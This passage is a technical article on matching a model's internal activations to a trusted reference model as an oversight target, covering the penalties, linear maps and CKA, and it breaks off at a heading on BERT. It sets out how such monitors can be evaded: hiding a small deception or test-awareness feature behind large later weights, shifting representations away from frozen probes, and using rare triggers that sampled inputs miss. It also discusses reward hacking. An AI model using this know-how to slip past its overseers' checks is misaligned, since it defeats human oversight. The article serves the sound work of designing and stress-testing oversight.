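# Matching a model's internal representations to a trusted model as an oversight target

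## Matching a model's activations to those of a trusted model

Representation matching trains a neural network to keep its internal activations close to those of another network. The training loss includes a penalty that increases as the difference between them grows. Engineers first used the method to make small, fast substitutes for large networks. In AI safety, the second network is one that developers already trust, and the method is used in the hope that a model with similar internal computations will also behave similarly. Whether this works depends on what the penalty compares and how much a model can change without increasing it.

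### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Models usually have from 12 to more than 100 layers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. They change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. The vector of activations at one layer for one input is the model's representation of that input at that layer. "Representation" can also mean the set of these vectors over many inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write this set as a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each neuron.

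Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, so that, in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the vector after layer *l* is

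$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}$$

The residual stream is a running vector that each layer reads its input from and writes its output back to, which makes it a natural place to compare two models. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

### Why overseers look inside a model

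Developers steer language models largely by reinforcing the answers that human raters prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human raters could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

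The model's written reasoning helps somewhat, but it often omits what drove the answer, according to work cited in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). A model might also behave well in training while pursuing some other aim. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to such failures.

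One way to oversee a model through its activations is to read them, and researchers have trained separate models to translate activations into plain language. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* notes that these translations can contain fabrications. They are also limited to what the translated activations encode. Matching instead compares the model's activations, without translating them, to those of a trusted reference, a model whose activations serve as the standard. The distance between the two is the oversight target, the measurable quantity that overseers train on or check as a stand-in for the behaviour they want.

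### The training loss

The scheme adds one term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{l\in S}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[d\big(A_l\,h_l(x;\theta),\;h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

θ is the weights of the model in training. The task loss measures how badly the model does at what the developers want it to learn, and everything after the first plus sign is the representation-matching penalty. The vector $h_l(x;\theta)$ holds the model's activations at layer *l* on input *x*, and $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ holds the reference's. The matrix $A_l$ is an optional linear map from the model's activations to the reference's coordinates, and is the identity when no map is needed. *S* is the set of layers, $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of comparison inputs, and *d* the distance. Training adjusts θ, and $A_l$ where there is one, while the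 reference stays fixed.

A simple instance is LDIFS, short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space". Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested a version for language models in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. This version uses the model before fine-tuning as the reference and the squared Euclidean distance between residual streams as *d*, with no linear map.

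The weight λ sets how much the match counts relative to the task. The penalty vanishes when λ is zero, and the model hardly moves from the reference when λ is very large. The right value depends on the units of the distance. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) chose a weight of 0.0001 because even small gradients from activations could change behaviour a great deal.

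That leaves four choices to the overseers: the reference, the comparison inputs, the layers and the distance.

### Which model to trust

The easiest reference to work with is an *earlier checkpoint* of the same model, meaning a saved copy of its weights. The two models have the same shape and start out identical, so the penalty begins at zero and needs no linear map. Developers who fine-tune through an adapter, a small set of added weights, don't need a separate copy of the original model because switching the adapter off recovers it. They still have to assume that the original can be trusted. Kaczér and colleagues, for example, "presume" that the starting model is aligned.

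A *different model*, usually a smaller one, makes sense when overseers can judge the small model's work but not the large one's. Burns and colleagues studied a related arrangement in which a small model supervises a large one through labels rather than activations. On language tasks, GPT-4 fine-tuned on the labels of a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two, so a strong model can outperform the weak model that supervises it. It is an open question whether the same holds for activations, which constrain a model more tightly than labels do. The two models also have no common coordinates. Neuron 50 in one doesn't correspond to neuron 50 in the other, and the models may differ in vector length and number of layers. Someone has to decide which layers to pair, and the penalty can require only linear alignment, meaning agreement after a linear map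 is applied to one side.

The last kind of reference is *the same model on a clean prompt*. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a remark that a maths expert usually picks (B), and (B) is wrong. The reference is the model's activations on the question without the remark, and the penalty pulls its activations on the question with the remark towards them. Irpan and colleagues take the clean activations from the model's weights from before this training. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) get the same effect by disabling the adapter. The overseers need to trust the model only on the clean prompt, which is a weaker assumption than trusting it everywhere.

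Each of these references is only as good as its own behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026) write in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that "agreement is not the same as alignment". If the reference flatters its users, a model that matches it perfectly will flatter them too.

### Inputs, layers and distance

The penalty acts only on inputs that pass through both models. The models can agree on all of these and still differ on a prompt that nobody included, so the choice of inputs matters most for rare situations, which are also the ones overseers tend to worry about. Developers can also choose which token positions to match within each input. Irpan and colleagues found that matching at every position made the model's behaviour diverge, and they restricted the penalty to the text that both prompts share at the end.

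Matching more layers constrains the model more tightly. Mukhoti and colleagues found that matching only the last layer was too weak for their purpose, so they also matched several internal layers. Kaczér and colleagues match every fifth layer to save memory, while Gautam and colleagues match all of them. Besides the residual stream, Gautam and colleagues also match the hidden activations inside the feed-forward networks and, separately, the weights that attention assigns to earlier tokens.

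The choice of distance determines which differences count. Squared Euclidean distance counts any difference between two activation vectors, while cosine distance counts only differences in direction. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment, compare how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another. If a model's activations are exactly the reference's with every sign flipped, squared distance counts this as a large mismatch, but a linear map that multiplies by minus one removes it. Klabunde and colleagues would call the two representations equivalent under that transformation, which is reasonable because a following layer could undo the flip. But a distance that ignores more transformations also distinguishes fewer models.

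### How this differs from a KL penalty

Developers already have a common way of holding a model near a reference, the KL penalty, which compares outputs only. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a prompt *x* and possible responses *y*,

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in large-scale training, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams removed the penalty, while the Kimi K2 team kept it.

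*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes what the penalty guarantees when an automatic checker grades a model's answers. Staying close to the reference limits how much the model's rate of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading) can change, so the rate is guaranteed to be low only if the reference's rate was also low. The penalty does not depend on which answers are correct. Kaczér and colleagues similarly object that it does not distinguish between types of change, so it resists a useful new skill as readily as a harmful one.

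An activation penalty has both of these limits, but it is also sensitive to how the model reaches its output. Two models might give the same probabilities on every sum in a test, one by calculating and the other by recalling memorized answers. The KL penalty between them would be zero, while their middle layers may look quite different. This advantage comes from the earlier layers and mostly disappears at the last one, because the output probabilities follow directly from the final state of the residual stream. If two models share an unembedding matrix and their final states match exactly, their outputs must match too.

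### Where the idea came from

The loss formula is older than its use in safety. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted to compress a wide image classifier, the teacher, into a thin but deeper student. Earlier work had trained students to imitate a teacher's outputs. Romero and colleagues added a "hint": a middle layer of the student had to predict a middle layer of the teacher. The student's layer was narrower, so they placed a small trained network, a regressor, between the two and minimized

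$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|u_h(x)-r\big(v_g(x)\big)\big\|^2$$

where $u_h$ is the teacher's layer, $v_g$ the student's and *r* the regressor. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61% accuracy, against 90.18% for its teacher with about 9 million.

Two details of that experiment matter for oversight. The hint was used only in the first stage, after which the whole student trained on the labels and the teacher's outputs, so the match gave the student a good starting point but did not constrain it afterwards. The student was also narrower than the teacher, whereas oversight usually involves matching a large model to a smaller trusted one, and the large model has capacity beyond what the match requires.

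In 2023, Mukhoti and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP, a model that links images to text, on one task damaged its ability to recognize things outside that task. Keeping its features close to the original's prevented more of this forgetting than keeping its weights close. They were not aiming at safety, but Kaczér and colleagues later borrowed the method as a possible defence against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flawed task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.

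Some alignment researchers proposed using people as the reference instead. They would train translators to convert a model's activations into recordings of human brain activity, or into written language, and back again, with a penalty for any information lost in the round trip. One worry was that the translators might develop a private code. If one swaps "red" for "blue" and the other swaps them back, nothing is lost, but the human-readable middle step is still wrong. A trusted model is a less ambitious reference than a human mind, but its activations can be read exactly on any input.

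### Three tests of soundness

A representation-matching penalty is sound as an oversight target if it passes three tests:

- **Absence.** A low penalty implies that the unwanted computation is absent.
- **Room to learn.** Wanted new abilities do not incur a high penalty.
- **Resistance to training.** Both of these still hold once the model has trained against the penalty.

The absence test can fail in two ways. The reference may already contain the unwanted computation, in which case a close match preserves it. Or the model may contain information or computation that has no counterpart in the reference and that the distance measure does not capture. Klabunde and colleagues warn that representations that look similar can lead to different outputs.

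Setting λ high enough secures absence, but it fails the room-to-learn test because the model never leaves the reference. Romero and colleagues noted a similar difficulty in 2014, when they found that a hint placed too deep in the student leaves it too little flexibility. Kaczér and colleagues judge defences by similar standards. A good defence prevents broad misalignment, lets the model learn benign tasks well, lets it pick up the narrow behaviour in its training data, and keeps its answers coherent. Their KL penalty did poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that called for behaviour unlike the original model's.

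Resistance to training is probably the hardest of the three to establish, since a measure that tracks a computation well in a finished model may stop tracking it once the model is trained to lower that measure. The clearest evidence so far comes from probes, small classifiers that detect a property from activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when the probes stay frozen, the training loss can fall to zero while the model keeps complying with harmful requests. Newly fitted probes still detected the harmfulness, so the model still represented it, but in a form the frozen probes missed. Training against continually updated probes did make the model safer. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports that training on internal representations reduced sycophancy, harmful text and reward hacking.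 However, removing a concept along a single direction did not stop the model from using it, because training moved the concept elsewhere.

A matching penalty covers more of a model's activations than a single probe does. It compares whole vectors, so the distance can still increase when a computation shifts from one direction to another within a matched layer. But the penalty does not cover layers outside *S* or inputs outside the comparison set. When a linear function maps a large model's activations to those of a small reference, the penalty also misses every direction that the map sends to zero.

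## What a matched representation does and does not fix

How tightly a penalty constrains a model depends on which layers and inputs it covers, how closely the activations match, and which direction any linear map runs. The simplest case is an exact match at a single layer.

### One matched layer

A chosen layer splits a network into an early part *h*, which turns an input into that layer's activations, and a late part *g*, which turns those activations into an output. The model computes $g(h(x))$ and the reference computes $g_{\text{ref}}(h_{\text{ref}}(x))$. A penalty of zero means $h(x)=h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ on every comparison input. The penalty does not constrain *g*, so two models could have identical activations at layer 10 and still answer every question differently.

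Matching the reference's activations at one layer probably does little to limit the information that reaches later layers, because language models seem to discard very little. If the reference's activations at layer 10 didn't show whether a prompt came from a tester or a customer, later layers could not treat the two differently. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard language models different prompts almost surely produce different activations. The activations are a smooth function of the weights, so the weights at which two given prompts produce the same activations form a set of measure zero, and neither random initialization nor gradient descent ends up in it. The team found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models, and their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact prompt from the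 activations at one layer. Later layers that receive a perfect copy of the reference's activations therefore still have the whole prompt to compute with, though a few layers may not be able to extract every detail.

### Every layer matched

Matching every layer closes this gap on the comparison inputs. If the two models' residual streams match before and after a layer, that layer added the same vector in both. The model therefore passes through the same states as the reference and, if the two share an unembedding matrix, gives the same probabilities. The match leaves open only how attention and the feed-forward network split the added vector between them within each layer.

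Matching representations on the comparison inputs does not guarantee a match on other inputs. Consider a neuron in a feed-forward network that receives activations *u* and outputs $\max(0,\,w\cdot u-b)$. If *b* exceeds $w\cdot u$ on every comparison input, the neuron outputs zero on all of them. The weights that carry its output onward can then take any value without changing any activation in the comparison. On another prompt where $w\cdot u$ exceeds *b*, the neuron switches on and those weights take effect. Klabunde and colleagues similarly warn that models' outputs may agree closely only because the test inputs were easy. Unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify the differences.

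### How later layers amplify a small mismatch

Training usually drives the penalty to a small number rather than to zero. How far a small mismatch can move the output depends on the *Lipschitz constant* of the later layers, the smallest *K* for which $\|g(a)-g(b)\|\le K\|a-b\|$ holds for all activations *a* and *b*. For a penalty at one layer with no linear map,

$$\|g(h)-g_{\text{ref}}(h_{\text{ref}})\|\;\le\;K\,\|h-h_{\text{ref}}\|\;+\;\|g(h_{\text{ref}})-g_{\text{ref}}(h_{\text{ref}})\|$$

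The product on the right is the mismatch times the Lipschitz constant. The last term measures how much the outputs of the two models' later layers differ when given identical activations. It is zero if the models share those layers. Otherwise, a penalty at one layer does not reduce it.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a version for linear maps. Pass one model's activations through a linear map *A* and into the late part of the other:

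$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{ref}}(Ah)-g_{\text{ref}}(h_{\text{ref}})\|^2\;\le\;K_{\text{ref}}^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Ah-h_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

As long as $K_{\text{ref}}$ is modest, a good linear fit therefore guarantees that the reference's later layers could work with the model's activations, but it doesn't constrain what the model's own later layers do with them.

The Lipschitz constant is usually large. For multiplication by a weight matrix, it is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The bounds for successive layers multiply, so ten layers that each stretch by at most 10 give a bound of ten billion. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers with 145 million parameters while capping this bound. With a bound below 10, the model reached 21% accuracy on internet text. They had to let the bound rise to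 $10^{264}$ to match an ordinary model's 39.4%. Self-attention has no finite constant unless its inputs stay within a bounded region, although *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that in practice they always do.

The bound of $10^{264}$ is far above typical behaviour, since the largest activation in that model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. The bound is too loose to show that amplification occurs, but it also means that a small penalty cannot rule it out. Limiting the weights would tighten the bound and make a small mismatch more informative. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45%, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and the one with the lower bound stayed more accurate when they altered the images to fool it. In the transformers, though, a tight bound reduced accuracy by about half.

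### The direction of the linear map

A linear map between two models can fit well in one direction and poorly in the other. Klabunde and colleagues describe a standard score for the fit. With *R* for the activations that the map starts from and *R′* for those it tries to predict, both centred to have mean zero,

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\min_W\|R'-RW\|_F^2}{\|R'\|_F^2}$$

This is the share of the variance in *R′* that the best linear map accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

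Predicting the reference from the model tests whether the model contains everything in the reference. Anything extra in the model makes no difference, because the map can give it zero weight. The training loss with a map $A_l$ from the model to the reference predicts in this direction. Predicting the model from the reference tests whether the model contains *only* what is in the reference, up to a linear map. Every addition, useful or harmful, lowers that score. Neuroscientists who compare artificial networks with brains call the two directions *forward* and *reverse* predictivity, with the brain as the reference.

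Reverse prediction also detects when a model computes something new from old information. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) gives an example in which *X* is a standard normal variable, one state is $(X,\,0)$ and the next is $(X,\,M(X^2-1))$. A linear map predicts the earlier state from the later one perfectly, but predicting the later state from the earlier one gives an $R^2$ of $1/(1+2M^2)$, or one third when *M* is 1. The second component adds no information beyond *X*, but a linear map cannot compute a square. This is useful for oversight because a model could misbehave by drawing new conclusions from facts that the reference also represents.

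Brain research offers a real example of this asymmetry. For years researchers mostly tested whether vision models could predict the activity of neurons, and many models did well. Muzellec and Kar then ran the test in reverse, with 1,320 images of objects such as bears, cars and faces, and 300 more in other styles such as drawings. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the models predicted the recorded neurons fairly well, but the neurons could not predict many of the models' internal features equally well. The models had passed the forward test despite having a good deal of extra structure. The summary of Muzellec and Kar's *Reverse Predictivity* (2025) reports that predictions from one monkey's neurons to another's were symmetric, which suggests that the method did not cause the mismatch.

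Fitted linear maps may also be so flexible that they distinguish poorly between systems, a concern that Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) describe in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are comparison inputs, a linear map can usually fit any reference perfectly. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) optimized random noise directly for similarity to neural recordings from monkeys. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a display. The plain regression score came close to its maximum, yet a decoder could not tell the two conditions apart as well in the optimized data as in the recordings. Testing the map on fresh inputs helps, but Cloos and colleagues found that even then a high score did not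 guarantee that the data encoded the task in the same way as the recordings did.

### A ten-feature example

Suppose the reference represents ten independent features, each with variance 1. The model represents the same ten plus an eleventh independent feature that takes the value $+s$ or $-s$ with equal probability and so has variance $s^2$. This feature might encode the model's prediction of whether someone is checking its work.

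To predict the reference from the model, the map copies the ten shared features and ignores the eleventh, so $R^2=1$ however large *s* is. To predict the model from the reference, the map again copies the ten. The best it can do for the eleventh is to guess the mean, because nothing in the reference correlates with it. The unexplained variance is $s^2$ out of a total of $10+s^2$, which gives

$$R^2=\frac{10}{10+s^2}$$

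| Variance of the extra feature ($s^2$) | Reference from model | Model from reference | Later weight that restores full size ($1/s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.990 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.999 | 10 |

When the feature's variance is 0.01, the reverse score looks almost perfect, but a single later weight of 10 can bring the feature back to the size of the others, so it can still determine the output. Centered kernel alignment is even less sensitive, at 0.953, 0.9995 and 0.999995 for the three rows. With squared distance and no map, the feature adds $s^2$ to the penalty, so halving the feature cuts that term to a quarter, while a later weight only has to double to compensate. When the feature helps with the task, training against the penalty therefore favours a small feature with large later weights. Weight decay and numerical noise limit how far this can go.

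In real layers, which have thousands of dimensions, a feature can go unnoticed even if it isn't small. With 1,000 shared features instead of ten, an extra feature with a full variance of 1 gives a reverse score of 1,000/1,001, again 0.999.

Like a small feature, a rare one barely changes the score. A feature that equals 1 on one comparison input in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.001, and in the ten-feature example the reverse score would be 0.9999. A feature that is 0 on all the comparison inputs adds nothing to any distance. In practice, the same is true of a feature that stays at some other constant, because the model can subtract the constant with a bias.

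The model can also lack a small feature that the reference has. If the reference has an eleventh feature with variance 0.01 that triggers refusals, and the model has lost it, predicting the reference from the model still gives a score of 0.999. An overseer who reads that score as near-perfect agreement would overlook the missing safeguard as easily as an added fault.

### Small but important features in trained networks

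Trained networks represent some important features with little variance, even when no penalty encourages it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, one with an easy linear rule and the other with a hard nonlinear one. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, and it computed both answers from its second-to-last layer by the same kind of linear classification. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard feature only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) first reported these experiments, and also found that the network's answers causally depended on these representations.

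The team then compared networks by how each arranged the same inputs relative to one another. A network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. If the easy-only network were a trusted reference, a model with an additional ability would score as a close match.

The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features they learn early take up more variance. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Features that occur less often in the data also tend to take up less variance.

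One possible fix is to rescale every direction to the same variance before comparing, so that small features count as much as large ones. Lampinen and colleagues caution that ignoring variance would introduce another large bias, because many components of a representation are noise. In their two-question network, at most two dimensions of the layer can affect the answers, so a rescaled penalty would mostly penalize differences that have no effect on them.

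Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system using it could run any computation while a probe could not read its internal states. Encrypted states still account for variance, however, so a reverse comparison would register them as an addition, though not one anybody could interpret, while a forward comparison would ignore them. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and it matters here mainly as proof that unreadable computation is possible.

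### Permitting extra structure or suppressing ability

Suppose a model can prove theorems that the reference cannot. Its outputs will differ from the reference's on prompts that ask for those proofs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that when outputs differ, activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. A more capable model must therefore contain extra structure somewhere. A penalty that uses a forward map allows added structure, even when it is harmful. Using a reverse map or an unmapped distance would penalize harmful additions, but also the ability that made the larger model worth training.

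A moderate weight on the penalty does not resolve this, because the penalty depends on variance, not harm. In the ten-feature example, a new skill that needs five more features of variance 1 lowers the reverse score to 10/15, or 0.667. A single feature of variance 0.01 that switches on deception lowers it only to 0.999. Any threshold low enough to allow the skill will also allow the deception. Broad skills probably need many features, while a decision to misbehave may need only one, so the penalty could well reduce ability more than misbehaviour.

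An experiment with vision models suggests what can happen when a model becomes easier to predict from its reference. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) added a training term that made the variance in one layer fall off more steeply from the largest component to the smallest. The reference was a set of recordings from 168 sites in monkey visual cortex, used only for testing. The share of the model's variance that the neurons could predict rose from 12% to as much as 29%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting the neurons. Its activity was also concentrated in fewer effective dimensions, so it became more predictable partly by becoming simpler. Fewer dimensions do not necessarily mean less ability, and a penalty aimed directly at reverse prediction might behave differently, but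 the result fits the dilemma.

Developers could make room for a new skill, such as theorem proving, by matching only the early layers and letting the skill form in the later ones, or by leaving theorem-proving prompts out of the comparison. Either choice removes oversight where the skill develops, and an unwanted computation could develop there too.

The dilemma is most serious when a strong model has to match a weaker one. It matters much less when the reference is the same model on a clean prompt, because that reference already has every skill the task requires.

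### How far matching every layer goes

The best reply to the dilemma is that matching all layers on a broad set of inputs leaves few places where an unwanted feature can have an effect. A later weight of 1/*s* can restore a hidden feature to full size, but once the result enters the residual stream, it shows up in the next matched layer and the penalty rises. The feature would have to stay small at every matched layer and grow only after the last one. If the outputs are matched too, the feature can't affect them on the comparison inputs. But this argument depends on which distance is used. Under a forward map, the unwanted feature could be large at every layer without adding to the penalty.

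Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give this intuition a mathematical basis in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider two networks that solve the same task and whose activations in two adjacent layers match up to a linear map (plus a constant). They conclude that the individual neurons must correspond one to one, up to rescaling, provided the task uses them. A typical neuron outputs zero below a threshold and rises above it, so its response bends at the threshold, and a linear map cannot remove or move that bend. If the neurons did not line up, the networks would disagree past the bend even if they agreed before it.

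The guarantee is stronger for harder tasks. Let *d* be the number of neurons in the layer and *m* the smallest number with which a network of that design could do the task equally well. At least a fraction *m*/*d* of the neurons must then correspond, which is 90% if the task needs 900 neurons out of 1,000. For an imperfect match the fraction is at least

$$\frac{m}{d}-\frac{\big(\|W\|\,\omega_l+\omega_{l+1}\big)^2}{\kappa^2 d}$$

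where $\omega_l$ and $\omega_{l+1}$ are the errors of the linear fit at the two layers, *W* is the weight matrix between them, and κ is a positive constant that depends on how close a correspondence one demands. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that for *minimal* networks, which have no redundant neurons, a linear match at the last layer almost always forces matches at every earlier layer. If these conditions held for a model and its reference, there would be little room for a different computation behind matching activations.

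The theorem's conditions exclude the cases that worry overseers most. It counts a neuron as used only if the task's inputs push it across its threshold, so it does not cover a neuron that stays off on all of them. The linear map must also be injective, meaning that it sends no direction to zero. A forward penalty does not require this, and no linear map from a wide layer into a narrower one can be injective. The theorem also assumes a match that already rules out extra structure on the task's inputs, so it cannot show that a forward match would rule out that structure.

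Even where the theory applies, nobody can yet convert a measured mismatch into a percentage of matching neurons, because Yamins and Nayebi did not compute constants such as κ. They argue that *m*/*d* is often moderate or high in real networks but say this needs measurement. They also find that in transformers, the neuron-level result holds inside the feed-forward networks but not for the coordinates of the residual stream. A similar result holds for attention heads. A penalty on both the residual stream and the inside of each layer is therefore closer to what the theory supports than a penalty on the residual stream alone.

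The comparison also depends on the breadth of the inputs. If one prompt in a million activates a feature, a random sample of 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. With ten million prompts the feature will almost certainly appear, but it will add only about a millionth as much to the average penalty as a constantly active feature would. Overseers would be more likely to catch it by checking the largest distance over all inputs instead of the mean. Some triggers, such as a news event that has not happened yet, will not appear in a sample of any size, so overseers would have to construct those inputs themselves.

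## Centered kernel alignment as a measure and as a training objective

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Unlike a penalty on squared distance, it doesn't require the models to share coordinates, so it works on models of different widths without a fitted map. Structure that only one model has lowers the CKA score, whereas a penalty with a forward map ignores whatever the model adds. Researchers widely use CKA to compare trained networks, but it is much less dependable as a training objective, mainly because it gives so much weight to the directions with the most variance.

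### How the score works

Linear CKA, the usual version, starts from the activations of both models on the same *n* inputs. Write them as matrices *X* and *Y*, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's mean so that every neuron averages zero. Then take the inner product of every pair of rows within each model. This gives two *n* × *n* tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. An entry is large and positive when the model represents two inputs in a similar way, and negative when it places them on opposite sides of the average. Finally, treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

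$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. For two models with one neuron each, it equals the squared correlation between the neurons.

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. The inner product is the linear kernel. Another kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), counts only nearby inputs as similar. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues brought CKA into the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) and found that the linear and RBF versions usually gave similar results.

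CKA is unchanged by rotating or reflecting a representation, reordering its neurons, adding a constant to one neuron or multiplying all neurons by the same number. Stretching one direction more than another does change it, so two representations can match perfectly up to a linear map and still have a low CKA. Suppose two networks compute the same two uncorrelated quantities, but one stores the first at ten times the size of the second and the other does the opposite. If later weights undo the difference, the networks compute the same function, yet their CKA is only 0.02. Yamins and Nayebi prove that there are exactly matched pairs of this general kind whose CKA is arbitrarily close to zero.

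### The case for CKA

Older measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are unaffected by stretching as well as rotation. Kornblith and colleagues argue that ignoring stretching discards too much information, even though the next layer can undo any invertible linear map. They prove that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples, a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score for every representation whose rows are linearly independent.

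They also argue that scale carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a representation would change how a network trains on it. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar large principal components, the directions that account for most of the variance. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score whether two networks share only their large components or only their small ones.

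To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design from different random starts. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the corresponding one. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with the CCA variants. The gap was much smaller in transformers, where every measure passed the test and linear CKA was not the best.

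That is good evidence that CKA can detect what two ordinary networks have in common, but an overseer also needs to know whether the score falls when one network has an additional feature that affects its behaviour.

### Small features and large ones

CKA can also be written in terms of principal components:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\lambda'_j\,\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}$$

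Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the *i*-th component of *X*, $u_i$ is a unit vector that lists each input's position along that component, and the primed symbols are the same quantities for *Y*. Each pair of components is weighted by the product of their variances, so a component with a tenth of the variance of another has about a hundredth of the influence.

This explains the CKA figures for the earlier example, in which the model has the reference's ten features plus an eleventh of variance $s^2$. The numerator is 10 and the denominator is the product of $\sqrt{10}$ for the reference and $\sqrt{10+s^4}$ for the model, so the score is $\sqrt{10/(10+s^4)}$.

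Procrustes similarity is a useful comparison. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and then takes the cosine between the two:

$$\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, whereas the squared Frobenius norm in CKA is the sum of their squares. In the example, the Procrustes cosine is $\sqrt{10/(10+s^2)}$.

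| Variance of the extra feature ($s^2$) | CKA | Procrustes cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.302 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 0.999995 | 0.9995 |

For a small feature of size $s$, CKA falls short of 1 by about $s^4/20$ and the Procrustes cosine by about $s^2/20$. Halving the feature's size cuts the CKA shortfall to a sixteenth, compared with a quarter for squared distance. Because CKA ignores overall scale, a model could reduce the shortfall just as much by enlarging its ten shared features and leaving the eleventh alone. The top row shows the opposite problem, where one large extra feature lowers CKA to 0.302 even though the other ten match perfectly.

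The same squaring affects features that the model loses. Cloos and colleagues calculated how much the similarity between a dataset and its altered copy falls when random noise of equal variance replaces one principal component. The drop in CKA is proportional to the square of the component's variance, while the drop in the Procrustes cosine is proportional to the variance itself. If a reference has ten features of variance 1 and a safeguard feature of variance 0.1, replacing the safeguard feature with noise leaves CKA at 0.999 and the Procrustes cosine at 0.990.

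### Deleting components from BERT

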